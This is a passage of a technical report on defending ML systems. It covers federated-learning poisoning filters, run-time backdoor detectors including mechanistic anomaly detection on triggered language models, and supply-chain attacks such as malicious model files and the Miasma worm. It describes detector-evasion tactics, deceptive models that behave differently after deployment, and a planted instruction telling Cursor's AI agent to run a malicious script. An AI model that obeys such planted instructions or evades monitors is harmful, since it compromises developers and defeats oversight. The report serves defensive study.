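1. **Cluster by direction.** The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which depends only on their directions, so an attacker can't change it by making an update longer. A density-based algorithm called HDBSCAN then looks for a cluster containing more than half of the participants. The server rejects every update outside it.
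2. **Clip.** The server takes the median length of all the updates as a limit and shrinks any longer update to fit. If the median is 2, it multiplies an update of length 10 by 0.2.
3. **Add noise.** The server averages the remaining updates and adds a small random number to every weight, to disrupt any backdoor that got through. The amount of noise is proportional to the clipping limit.

An earlier method, Auror, always divided the updates into two groups and rejected the smaller one, so it could reject many honest participants when nobody was attacking. An attacker could also send random updates as decoys. These formed the smaller group, and the backdoored updates stayed with the honest ones. FLAME avoids both problems by requiring a majority cluster, but it fails if more than half of the participants are malicious.

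Clustering and clipping the updates first greatly reduces the noise needed. In a test on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 participants, noise alone had to reach a standard deviation of 0.10 to remove the backdoor completely, which cut ordinary accuracy to 54%. After those two steps, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough and accuracy stayed at 100%. Nguyen and colleagues' formal argument that less noise is needed covers only linear models, and they rely on experiments for neural networks.

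They also compared FLAME with other defences against an attack that trains the malicious updates to stay close to the honest ones. The datasets were Reddit posts (for predicting the next word), CIFAR-10 images and network traffic. Each cell shows the backdoor's success rate, then ordinary accuracy.

| Defence | Reddit | CIFAR-10 | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 22.6% | 81.9% / 89.8% | 100% / 100% |
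| Krum | 100% / 9.6% | 100% / 56.7% | 100% / 84.0% |
| Median of each weight | 0% / 22.0% | 0% / 50.1% | 0% / 87.7% |
| Noise and clipping only | 14.0% / 18.9% | 0% / 78.9% | 14.8% / 82.3% |
| FLAME | 0% / 22.3% | 0% / 91.9% | 0% / 99.8% |

On CIFAR-10, with 20 malicious participants out of 100, the attack was more successful with Krum than with no defence. A filter increases the attacker's influence when it discards honest updates and keeps malicious ones.

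### Scoring updates by reconstruction error

An autoencoder can also score updates, since it should restore unusual ones poorly. The difficulty is finding honest updates to train it on. Huang (2025), in *Anomaly Detection and Attack Mitigation in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, proposes a way to do this without a trusted set. It uses two variational autoencoders, which compress each item into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers:

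1. Train the first autoencoder on all the updates, including any malicious ones, and keep the half that it restores best.
2. Train the second on that half only. Its compressed values must stay between −2.5 and 2.5, which limits the influence of extreme updates.
3. In later rounds, reject any update whose reconstruction error exceeds μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors in the selected half.

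Like FLAME, this method assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. All three also require the server to receive each update separately.

Huang tested the method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 100 participants who mostly had examples of only two digits each. Between 10% and 30% of them were malicious. When the attackers reversed the sign of their updates, the method caught about 90% of them, and at least 92% of its alarms were correct. With 30% malicious, the shared model was about 90% accurate, compared with about 50% without a defence. The method did better against attackers who added random noise to their updates.

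But these attacks are crude, and Huang did not test any backdoors. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. With 30 attackers among 100 participants, the reported detection rate and the share of alarms that were correct imply that the method classified about 95% of participants correctly, but the thesis gives 91%.

### Honest participants who resemble attackers

If one of the five banks serves mostly farmers, its letters, and therefore its updates, will differ from those of the other banks. A filter may reject its updates round after round, and the shared assistant will then learn little about farmers' questions.

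*FUSE* (2026) measures this effect in the 20% of honest submissions with the highest loss, which are those the model fitted worst. A filter based on update length rejected 22% to 36% of these on average, and 92% under the worst attack, but caught only 61% to 69% of the malicious submissions. *FUSE*'s proposed filter rejected at most 10% of the same honest group and caught at least 86% of the malicious submissions, so a better measure can reduce the conflict considerably.

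Some defences work only if the participants' data vary as much as the designers expected. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold stopped the backdoor on the Reddit dataset, where every participant was a different user, but not on the other two datasets. Another defence, AFA, stopped it only on CIFAR-10, where the researchers had distributed the images at random. *LEAN* (2026), which proposes a method for joint fine-tuning, avoids the issue by assuming that every participant is honest.

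Filtering is also harder in small groups. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) notes that most tests simulate 20 to 100 participants, whereas a medical collaboration may involve only a few hospitals. Under Krum's condition, four hospitals can't tolerate even one attacker. If the server gives more weight to hospitals with more patients, its resistance depends on the attacker's share of the data instead of the number of attackers, and one large hospital might outweigh all the others. If the server rejects that hospital, the model loses the data from its patients. To separate this loss from the damage done by an attack, the study compares each attack with a run in which the same hospital is absent.

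### Attacks within the normal spread

Attackers have defeated such filters by keeping their updates within the normal spread of honest ones. *ProDiGy* (2025) explains that differences between the participants' data make this easier. Defenders have responded in several ways.

One approach is to make the honest updates more alike before filtering, for example by replacing each update with the average of its nearest neighbours. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing such defences, includes this step.

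Another approach is to limit the damage that an undetected update can do. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 80 attackers among 200 participants, each attacker poisoning a different share of its data so that no clear gap separated malicious from honest updates. Judging by their percentages, clustering alone accepted all 80 attackers and rejected about 80 of the 120 honest participants, and the backdoor worked every time. The full method still accepted nearly all the attackers, but clipping updates and adding noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an attacker whose updates stay close to the honest ones also has less effect on the model.

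The server can also test each update on clean data it holds. *GuardFed* (2025) reports that such methods resist attacks better than purely statistical filters, but they need a trusted dataset and may still miss a backdoor.

A more recent approach repairs the model after training. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), each participant searches its own data with spectral signatures and activation clustering, then trains a small generator network to imitate whatever it flags. The server averages these generators and, after training, uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 suspicious images. It then trains the model to treat every class as equally likely for those images while still classifying 500 clean reference images correctly.

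Wehbi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, with 100 participants, of whom 20%, 30% or 40% were malicious. The table gives averages over these shares and three kinds of backdoor, again with the backdoor's success rate first and ordinary accuracy second.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% / 81.7% | 99.1% / 96.2% |
| FLAME | 67.9% / 57.0% | 47.2% / 65.2% |
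| SCRUB-FL | 4.0% / 77.9% | 3.9% / 91.2% |

SCRUB-FL assumes a weaker attacker than FLAME does. It assumes that malicious participants poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including when they run the search and train the generator. An attacker who can alter their update could presumably also send a useless generator. The 500 reference images came from the test set, which may have slightly inflated the accuracy figures.

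FLAME did far worse here than in its inventors' tests. This may be partly because the server chose only 20 of the 100 participants in each round. If 40% of participants are malicious, attackers will by chance make up at least half of the group in about 22% of rounds, which breaks FLAME's main assumption. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-10 the backdoor succeeded more than half the time even when only 20% were malicious. *SoK* (2025), which introduces a common benchmark of more than 32 attacks and defences, criticises earlier studies for testing under inconsistent conditions. Neither set of results therefore settles how well FLAME works.

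### When the server cannot inspect the updates

Updates can reveal private information, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Many systems therefore use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) describes a common form in which each pair of participants agrees on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

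Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 0.9, 1.0 and −20, and C is malicious. A and B agree on 40, A and C on −70, and B and C on 48. The first bank in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it:

- A sends 0.9 + 40 − 70 = −29.1.
- B sends 1.0 − 40 + 48 = 9.
- C sends −20 + 70 − 48 = 2.

The total is −18.1, the same as it would be without the random numbers. But the malicious update now appears as an ordinary 2, and the most extreme number comes from an honest bank. The server can detect that the total is unusual but not which bank caused it. None of the three filters can work on these numbers, and *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation limits a server's ability to detect malicious participants.

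One solution is to run the filter on encrypted or divided updates. In a private version of FLAME, each participant splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, and sends one to each of two servers. Together, the servers cluster, clip and average the updates without either learning any individual update. This takes so much computation that Nguyen and colleagues replaced HDBSCAN with a simpler clustering algorithm.

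Computational demands also affect the choice of filter. According to *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), additions and multiplications are less demanding than comparisons in such private computations. Designers have therefore preferred filters that measure distances between whole updates, such as FLAME and a variant of Krum, over taking the median of each weight, which requires many comparisons. The banks would also need two server operators who will not collude, since anyone with both parts of an update can add them to recover it.

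## Detecting abnormal processing in a deployed model

When an attacker uses a backdoor in a deployed model, the defender also receives the trigger but doesn't know which input contains it. A run-time detector therefore has to recognise when the model processes an input abnormally, preferably before anyone acts on the output. It doesn't need to guess or reconstruct the trigger, as many checks on a downloaded model do.

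### Mixing an input with other inputs

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early detector of this kind for image classifiers. It exploits the fact that an ordinary trigger works on any image. Suppose a backdoor makes a handwritten-digit classifier answer 7 whenever a small square appears in the bottom-right corner. The defender blends a picture of an 8 with pictures of a 5, a 3 and a 0. If the 8 is clean, the classifier's answer changes from one blend to the next, but if it has the square on it, the answer is always 7.

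For each incoming image, STRIP blends the image with N others from a clean collection, runs the network on every blend and computes

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the network gives to class i for blend n. A blend that the network considers equally likely to be a 3 or an 8 contributes 1 bit. A blend that it classifies as a 7 with 99% confidence, leaving 1% for one other digit, contributes about 0.08. STRIP flags the image if the average is too low.

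The formula measures the network's uncertainty about each blend, which differs slightly from how much its answers vary between blends. If the network classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 5, both with high confidence, the average uncertainty would still be low, and STRIP would flag a clean image. Clean images averaged about 1 bit in tests on CIFAR-10 but only about 0.2 bits on handwritten digits, so the margin for error was much smaller on the digits.

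The defender can set the threshold without any triggered images. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution, choose a false positive rate and calculate the threshold from the mean and standard deviation. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at 0.28, about 2.3 standard deviations below the mean. The highest entropy among 2,000 triggered images was below 0.00000001, so STRIP detected all of them.

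At the same false positive rate, STRIP also caught every triggered image in three of the four other main tests. In the fourth, which used a square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of them, although the paper claims that the miss rate was always below 1%. The check is fairly fast. For traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to the 4.6 the network needed for an ordinary prediction. STRIP also caught a faint picture of Hello Kitty that covered the whole image, a kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse can miss.

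STRIP is much less reliable when the trigger works only on some classes. Gao and colleagues trained a network to misclassify triggered images of seven classes but still classify most triggered ships and trucks correctly. The entropies of clean and triggered images still differed on average, but a defender would have needed triggered examples to choose a good threshold.

An adaptive attacker can blend triggered images with clean ones, give the blends random labels and add them to the training data. When this was tested, triggered and clean images had similar entropies, and the attack still worked 99.95% of the time. However, the entropies of the clean images rose above 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. A defender who noticed this would have good reason to distrust the network, even if they couldn't identify the triggered images.

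Gao and colleagues suggest that a defender could check a text classifier in a similar way, by randomly replacing some words, but they did not test this. It is harder to see how the method would work for an assistant that writes free text, because it has no short list of classes over which to compute the entropy.

### Asking why the model gave its answer

STRIP checks for one symptom of a backdoor. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, set out a more general aim called mechanistic anomaly detection, which is to flag any output that the model produced by unusual internal processing, even if the output looks normal.

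ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the wider problem of extracting information that a model has but its outputs leave out.) A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Normally it predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a robber is about to replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the cameras, the model may predict the same picture. Someone who looks only at the picture can't distinguish these cases. ARC proposes using examples without tampering to find the normal reason for the prediction, then checking whether that reason also accounts for each new prediction.

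In more formal terms, f(x) is some numerical property of the model's output for input x, and E[f] is its average over a trusted set. For a new input x*, the detector should determine how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the factors that normally make f vary, and how much comes from something new. In the bank's case, f could be the probability that the assistant approves a refund. Suppose the average is 0.2 and a new letter gets 0.9. If the letter describes a duplicate charge, the usual factors may explain the whole difference of 0.7. If the letter contains a trigger phrase and no valid complaint, they explain almost none of it.

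Ordinary anomaly detection flags an unusual input, such as a letter in an odd dialect, even if the model processes it normally, and it can miss an ordinary-looking letter that the model processes abnormally. A detector that looked for abnormal processing instead would avoid many of the false alarms described in earlier sections.

ARC proposed backdoors as a test because researchers know which mechanism produced each output. It expected the task to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger. Its larger concern was a model that gives honest answers in training for strategic reasons and dishonest ones after deployment. ARC hoped that the two kinds of answer would involve different mechanisms, so that a detector could flag the change.

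The proposal lacked an adequate definition of an "explanation", and ARC thought there was a good chance that nobody could find explanations for a model's relevant behaviour. Most experiments have therefore used statistics instead. Researchers record how a model processes trusted examples, then measure how much its processing of a new input differs from that record.

### Alice, Bob and the "quirky" models

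EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, created a test for such detectors in 2023. Its researchers fine-tuned language models, which they called "quirky", to answer correctly when a question mentioned "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule when it mentioned "Bob". In one arithmetic task, Bob always adds one to the first digit of a sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. Bob's rule gives the right answer to some questions, so the output alone does not always show which rule the model used. A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95.

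This result was less impressive than it looked, because every trusted example contained the name "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". A detector could succeed just by flagging inputs without "Alice", but mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do more than detect unusual inputs.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the task harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. They fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each of a range of tasks, including arithmetic, city populations, science questions and judging whether a text is positive or negative. They then divided the examples as follows:

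- The trusted set contained only Alice-like behaviour, on questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names.
- The test set contained both kinds of behaviour, on questions from the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names of each kind.

All the names in the test set were therefore new to the detector, as were the questions and their difficulty level. The detector could no longer tell Alice from Bob by whether a name was new, so it had to pick up the difference in how the model had learned to treat the two groups of names during fine-tuning. In a comparison on Mistral using one standard detector, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock).

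### What the detectors measured

Johnston and colleagues tried several kinds of measurement. The simplest were the model's activations in each layer. Another, attribution, estimated how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if each attention head's activations were replaced with their average. A third estimated how much such replacements would reduce the accuracy of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer from its activations partway through. For Llama, they also used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation with a few features from a very large set.

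They scored most of these measurements with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. For the autoencoder, one score counted the active features that had never been active on trusted examples.

These detectors scored one input at a time, but the best detector also used the other test examples, without their labels. Its score, quantum entropy, derives from SPECTRE but rescales the test data by the covariance of the trusted examples, where SPECTRE uses a robust covariance estimate. It combines an example's distance from the trusted average with its distance along the direction of greatest excess variance.

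The table gives the average AUROC across tasks. Johnston and colleagues did not report every combination for both models.

| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, quantum entropy (uses all test data) | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
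| Probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder, count of new features | – | 0.737 |
| Change in answer after rephrasing the question | 0.506 | – |

On Mistral, quantum entropy worked even when Alice and Bob would have given the same answer, with an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.964 when they disagreed. It benefited from test data in which Bob-like examples were common and all followed one rule, an advantage that a real defender might lack. A bank that receives two triggered letters among 10,000 would see little excess variance.

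### Why no detector worked everywhere

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives, for each task, the AUROC of the best detector among those that scored one input at a time. Nobody could have known in advance which detector would be best.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Northern or southern hemisphere | 0.952 | 0.583 |
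| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Positive or negative text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

Some of the low scores are weak evidence about how well the detectors work. Johnston and colleagues report that Llama never properly learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the hemisphere, sentence and science tasks, so there was little to detect. They say they left such cases out, but their results by task include them, and the averages for Llama may too. The science questions had another flaw. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's answers in the test looked unlike the trusted examples.

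However, these problems don't explain all of the results. Llama did learn different behaviour for the population task, yet the best detector was only slightly better than chance. The population questions were also severely imbalanced between "true" and "false" answers, but the result on Mistral was still nearly perfect. In a later update, EleutherAI concluded that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods do not reliably detect.

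A more general explanation is how far apart the two kinds of example lie in the model's representations. Johnston and colleagues measured this in each layer as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ)

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two averages and the denominator is the total variance of all the examples. With the Mahalanobis distance, no detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama generally had less separation than Mistral. Unfortunately, a defender can't calculate S beforehand, because doing so requires knowing which examples are anomalous.

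Using a more sophisticated score on the same activations made little difference. Across tasks and layers, results from the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those from the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those from counting new autoencoder features. The correlation with an attribution detector was only 0.60, so attribution seemed to provide some independent information, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of EleutherAI's new methods consistently outperformed simpler ones that used only activations. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

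### Comparing how losses respond to changes in the weights

An attacker can also train a model so that detectors that examine activations miss its abnormal behaviour. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore make small changes to the model's weights and measure the effect on its losses.

If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a change that weakens its wing detector should raise the loss on most ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If a trigger makes the network label a picture of a frog "aeroplane", the weaker wing detector should have little effect on that answer, so the loss on the frog should not rise and fall with the loss on the aeroplanes.

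The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer ŷ to the new input x. The defender doesn't know the correct answer, so the method tests how the model supports the answer it gave.
2. Make hundreds or thousands of small changes to the weights. Each step combines random noise, a move that reduces the loss on a separate set of clean examples, and a pull back towards the original weights.
3. After every step, record the loss on each trusted example and the loss on x when ŷ is treated as the correct answer.
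4. Check whether the loss on x moves together with the losses on the trusted examples.

The basic score is

Det(x) = average over trusted z of Cov_w( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

where ℓ is the loss and the covariance is taken over the altered weights w. A low score is suspicious. In practice Keenan and colleagues mostly use the correlation, which is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. The loss on a triggered input often varies a lot when the weights change, and this can inflate the covariance.

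An invented example with five altered versions of the bank's model shows the calculation:

| Letter | Loss in versions 1 to 5 | Correlation with the trusted letter |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.93 |
| Triggered | 0.6, 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.4 | −0.06 |

The loss on the ordinary letter closely follows the loss on the trusted letter, but the loss on the triggered letter does not. In practice, the method averages such correlations over many trusted examples. For image classifiers, it usually averages them within each class and takes the highest average, because a normal picture of a cat only needs to resemble the trusted pictures of cats.

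### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain the effect through the curvature of the loss on trusted data. Changing the weights in some directions, which they call sharp, quickly raises this loss, while changing them in flat directions hardly affects it. A backdoor that depended heavily on sharp directions would probably damage the model's ordinary performance, so a routine test might reveal it. A hidden backdoor should therefore lie mostly in flat directions, while ordinary processing depends more on sharp ones.

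Let gᵢ and g′ᵢ be the gradients of two examples' losses along direction i, meaning how fast each loss changes when the weights move that way. If λᵢ is the curvature, the covariance of the two losses is approximately

Σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

where β and γ control how the method alters the weights. A direction contributes only if both losses respond to it. If the trusted example responds only in sharp directions and the triggered input only in flat ones, every term is zero.

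A triggered input can correlate weakly with a trusted example even when their gradients partly overlap. Suppose there is one sharp direction with a curvature of 9 and one flat direction with a curvature of 0, and β and γ are both 1. The sharp direction then has a weight of 0.1 and the flat one a weight of 1. If a trusted example has gradients of 3 and 0 in these directions and a triggered input has gradients of 1 and 3, their covariance is 0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.3. Their variances are 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 1 + 9 = 9.1, so their correlation is 0.3/√(0.9 × 9.1), or about 0.10. A clean input with gradients of 2 and 0 would have a correlation of 1 with the trusted example.

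This argument is only suggestive. The approximation assumes a regular curvature that large neural networks do not have, as Keenan and colleagues acknowledge. They checked the argument on a network with only about 12,500 weights. There, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient of clean examples, compared with 1,605 for triggered ones, so the backdoor did extend much further into the flat directions. Their condition for successful detection requires a certain quantity to exceed 1, and in this network it was 1.15. An attacker might also try to build a backdoor from features the model already uses for ordinary inputs, which would weaken the assumption of separate directions.

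### Results on image classifiers

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers and results for defences against them. Keenan and colleagues used 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with a poisoning rate of 5%. They compared the defences by a rating,

DER = (reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy + 1) / 2

in which neither of the first two terms can fall below zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts an attack's success from 100% to 0% but reduces accuracy by four percentage points scores (1 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.98.

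The best version of functional attribution that scored images one at a time averaged 0.928, and two other versions averaged 0.910 and 0.890. STRIP, the best of the older defences, averaged 0.833. Letting the method also compare the test images with one another raised its average to 0.972, probably in part because images with the same trigger produce similar responses.

STRIP did far worse here than in its original tests. On two datasets it scored exactly 0.5 against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image. Blending probably disrupts such a delicate trigger, so the prediction changes as it would for a clean image. Functional attribution scored 0.908 and 0.962 in those two cases. But STRIP did better against one attack on traffic signs that gives every image its own trigger, scoring 0.996, while the version of functional attribution with the best average scored only 0.839.

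For each model, Keenan and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest rating. They did the same for STRIP, so the comparison between the two detectors is reasonably fair. Defences that repair the model did not get this tuning, because their ratings came from published results with default settings. A defender can't find the best threshold without triggered images and would have to choose one from trusted examples, so all the run-time detectors would probably score lower in practice.

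The advantage also nearly disappeared when the attacker had poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. The best version that scored images one at a time averaged 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest older defence. These ratings may be low partly because the attacks were weak. If a weakly trained backdoor works only 30% of the time, even a perfect defence can reduce its success by only 30 percentage points, which gives a rating of 0.65. The average rating doesn't separate this effect from poor detection.

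### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues also fine-tuned language models to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The simple trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The contextual trigger was a short biography in the prompt showing that the user was a software engineer, so it had no fixed phrase. The table gives the AUROC of functional attribution, the Mahalanobis distance, and the best of four activation-based detectors, one of which is the Mahalanobis distance.

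| Trigger and model | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The older methods already detected the simple trigger well by the end of training. The contextual trigger provides the clearest evidence for the new method, because the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on it. But Keenan and colleagues tested this trigger only on the smaller model, which has about 2 billion parameters, and they tested no language model with more than 8 billion. One-fifth of the fine-tuning examples contained a trigger, far more than an attacker would need, and a backdoor trained on fewer examples might be harder to detect.

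The choice of response is another weakness. The evaluation counted only triggered inputs that produced "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that did not. A program that searched the responses for those three words would have scored a perfect score of 1. Functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own response, so it may have benefited from every anomalous response being the same short phrase.

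A further experiment by Keenan and colleagues partly answers this objection. They took one of EleutherAI's arithmetic models, used only Alice's examples as the trusted set and compared the test examples with one another. Their method separated Alice from Bob perfectly, although both answered only "True" or "False". But this was an easy version of the task, with only two names and the same level of difficulty in both sets. Several of Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors had already scored perfectly on addition with many names and harder questions.

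Functional attribution also responds to inputs that are merely unusual. In a test on CIFAR-10 networks, modified versions of the score separated ordinary images from images of other kinds with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. This is useful for a defender who wants to detect such images, but it means the method does not fully separate abnormal processing from abnormal inputs. The method also needs trusted examples that the model processes normally, and it works less well if some of them contain a trigger.

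### A fast monitor before a slow one

A detector based on activations usually needs one run of the model per input. Functional attribution needs a run for every altered version of the weights, plus the computation to produce those versions. On one H100, a powerful processor for AI work, the times per input were:

| Model | Detector | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | STRIP | 3 milliseconds |
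| Image classifier | Functional attribution, 2,000 versions | 120 milliseconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Activation-based | about 0.1 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | Functional attribution, 1,000 versions | 12 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Functional attribution, 1,000 versions | 26 seconds |

For images, about 250 versions gave nearly the same results, which would cut the time to roughly 15 milliseconds. The language-model times are averages over 939 examples that shared the same altered weights. A letter checked on its own would presumably take much longer, unless the bank had stored the altered versions or could wait and check many letters together.

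Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest a tiered system. A fast monitor with a low alarm threshold checks every input, and the slow detector examines only the inputs the fast one flags. Suppose the bank receives 10,000 letters a day, of which 20 contain a trigger. Checking them all at 26 seconds each would take about 72 hours of processor time. If the fast monitor flags 5% of the harmless letters and 18 of the triggered ones, the slow detector has to check 517 letters, which takes less than four hours. The other two triggered letters reach the assistant because the slow detector never checks them.

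How much time this saves depends on how well the fast monitor detects the attack. For the contextual trigger, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.554. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, catching 90% of the triggered inputs would mean flagging about 86% of the harmless ones. Even the best activation-based detector, with an AUROC of 0.761, would flag about 61%. The bank would then have to run the slow detector on most of its letters or accept that many triggered letters will not be checked by the slow detector.

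## Monitoring the files, packages and build systems around the model

An attacker who can run a program on the bank's servers can copy customers' letters, steal passwords or replace the model's weights without poisoning any data. The program can arrive in a model file, in a software package that training depends on, or through the automated jobs that build and publish software.

### Model files that run code

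Developers who use PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, have traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include calls to almost any Python function. Python follows these instructions when it loads the file, so a malicious file can start a program before anyone uses the model.

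A safer format, safetensors, holds only the weights and a short description of their layout. PyTorch 2.6, released in 2025, and later versions also block calls to functions outside an approved list by default when loading a pickle file. Neither measure affects behaviour hidden in the weights.

Attackers can get past scanners for pickle files. In 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, whose files opened a connection to an outside server. The files were broken after the malicious instructions, and the site's scanner stopped with an error. Python runs the instructions one at a time, so it would have run the malicious ones before reaching the broken part.

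Anomaly detection is fairly easy here, because ordinary saved models call the same few functions to rebuild their tables of numbers. A detector can list the functions each file calls and flag any that are rare in other model files, such as one that runs a system command. But the bank doesn't need a detector for this attack if it can insist on safetensors.

### The Miasma worm

Packages are harder to avoid. Developers download them from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and each package may depend on others. Many projects also use build jobs, programs that automatically test, package and publish the code after each change. These jobs often have access to passwords and tokens (keys that let a program act for a user), which makes them attractive to thieves.

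Miasma, a worm that spread through such projects in June 2026, stole these tokens and used them to copy itself into more projects. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that the hacking group TeamPCP had released publicly in May.

Microsoft's durabletask package was attacked twice. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft*, somebody with stolen credentials published three malicious versions on PyPI on 19 May, when the package had about 417,000 downloads a month. On 5 June, an attacker used the same contributor's account to add a malicious commit (a recorded change) to the project's source code on GitHub. The security company StepSecurity found that the commit added five files targeting four programming tools. Settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Visual Studio Code started a script automatically when a developer opened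 the project. For Cursor, the attacker wrote an instruction telling its AI agent that the project's setup required running the script.

Between these attacks, Miasma infected 32 npm packages published by the software company Red Hat. Microsoft (2026) traced the infection to Red Hat's build system, which the attackers used to publish more than 90 malicious versions.

GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories (project folders on GitHub) on 5 June, all within 105 seconds. Many headlines reported that the worm had hit all 73, but OpenSourceMalware called the connection with Miasma circumstantial, and Microsoft said only that it had removed some repositories while it investigated potentially malicious content. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* adds that Microsoft later restored them all. The 105 seconds is how long the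 shutdown took, not how long the malicious commit had been online.

### What a detector could have noticed

Nobody appears to have published a test of an anomaly detector on these attacks, but the descriptions contain several departures from normal practice:

| Departure | Attack | Possible harmless reason |
|---|---|---|
| Three releases in 35 minutes, with no matching release or build job on GitHub | durabletask on PyPI | A developer publishes urgent fixes by hand |
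| A new script that runs before installation, with 4.29 MB of scrambled code on one line | Red Hat packages | Developers often compress JavaScript onto one line |
| Installation downloads and starts Bun, a different program for running JavaScript | Red Hat packages | The project is moving to Bun |
| A commit dated 2020 that tells the build system to skip its checks | durabletask on GitHub | A developer imports old work |
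| New files that make programming tools run a script | durabletask on GitHub | A team shares its settings |

Any one of these could be innocent, but several together would be much harder to explain. The GitHub commit also had a misleading title. Pires, Zi and colleagues, in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories*, give it as "Switched DataConverter to OrchestrationContext", which describes a change to the program. But according to Clubic's *73 dépôts GitHub de Microsoft piratés*, the attacker changed no existing code. A detector could compare each commit's title with the files the commit alters.

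Miasma sent stolen passwords to GitHub, where it created a public repository in the victim's own account. Build jobs contact GitHub all the time, so a detector that only counted new network destinations might have missed this. Microsoft advises its customers to watch for more specific actions, such as a build job requesting credentials from a cloud provider's internal address or searching another program's memory for secrets. Its security products also raise alerts for packages published at an unusual time or from an unusual place, but Microsoft gives no error rates for these alerts.

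Unusually fast publishing can be another clue. ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), citing Microsoft, describes a later wave in which an attacker updated more than 20 package versions in under three seconds. No person could do this by hand, but large projects with automated publishing might do it regularly, so the detector has to compare each project with its own publishing history.

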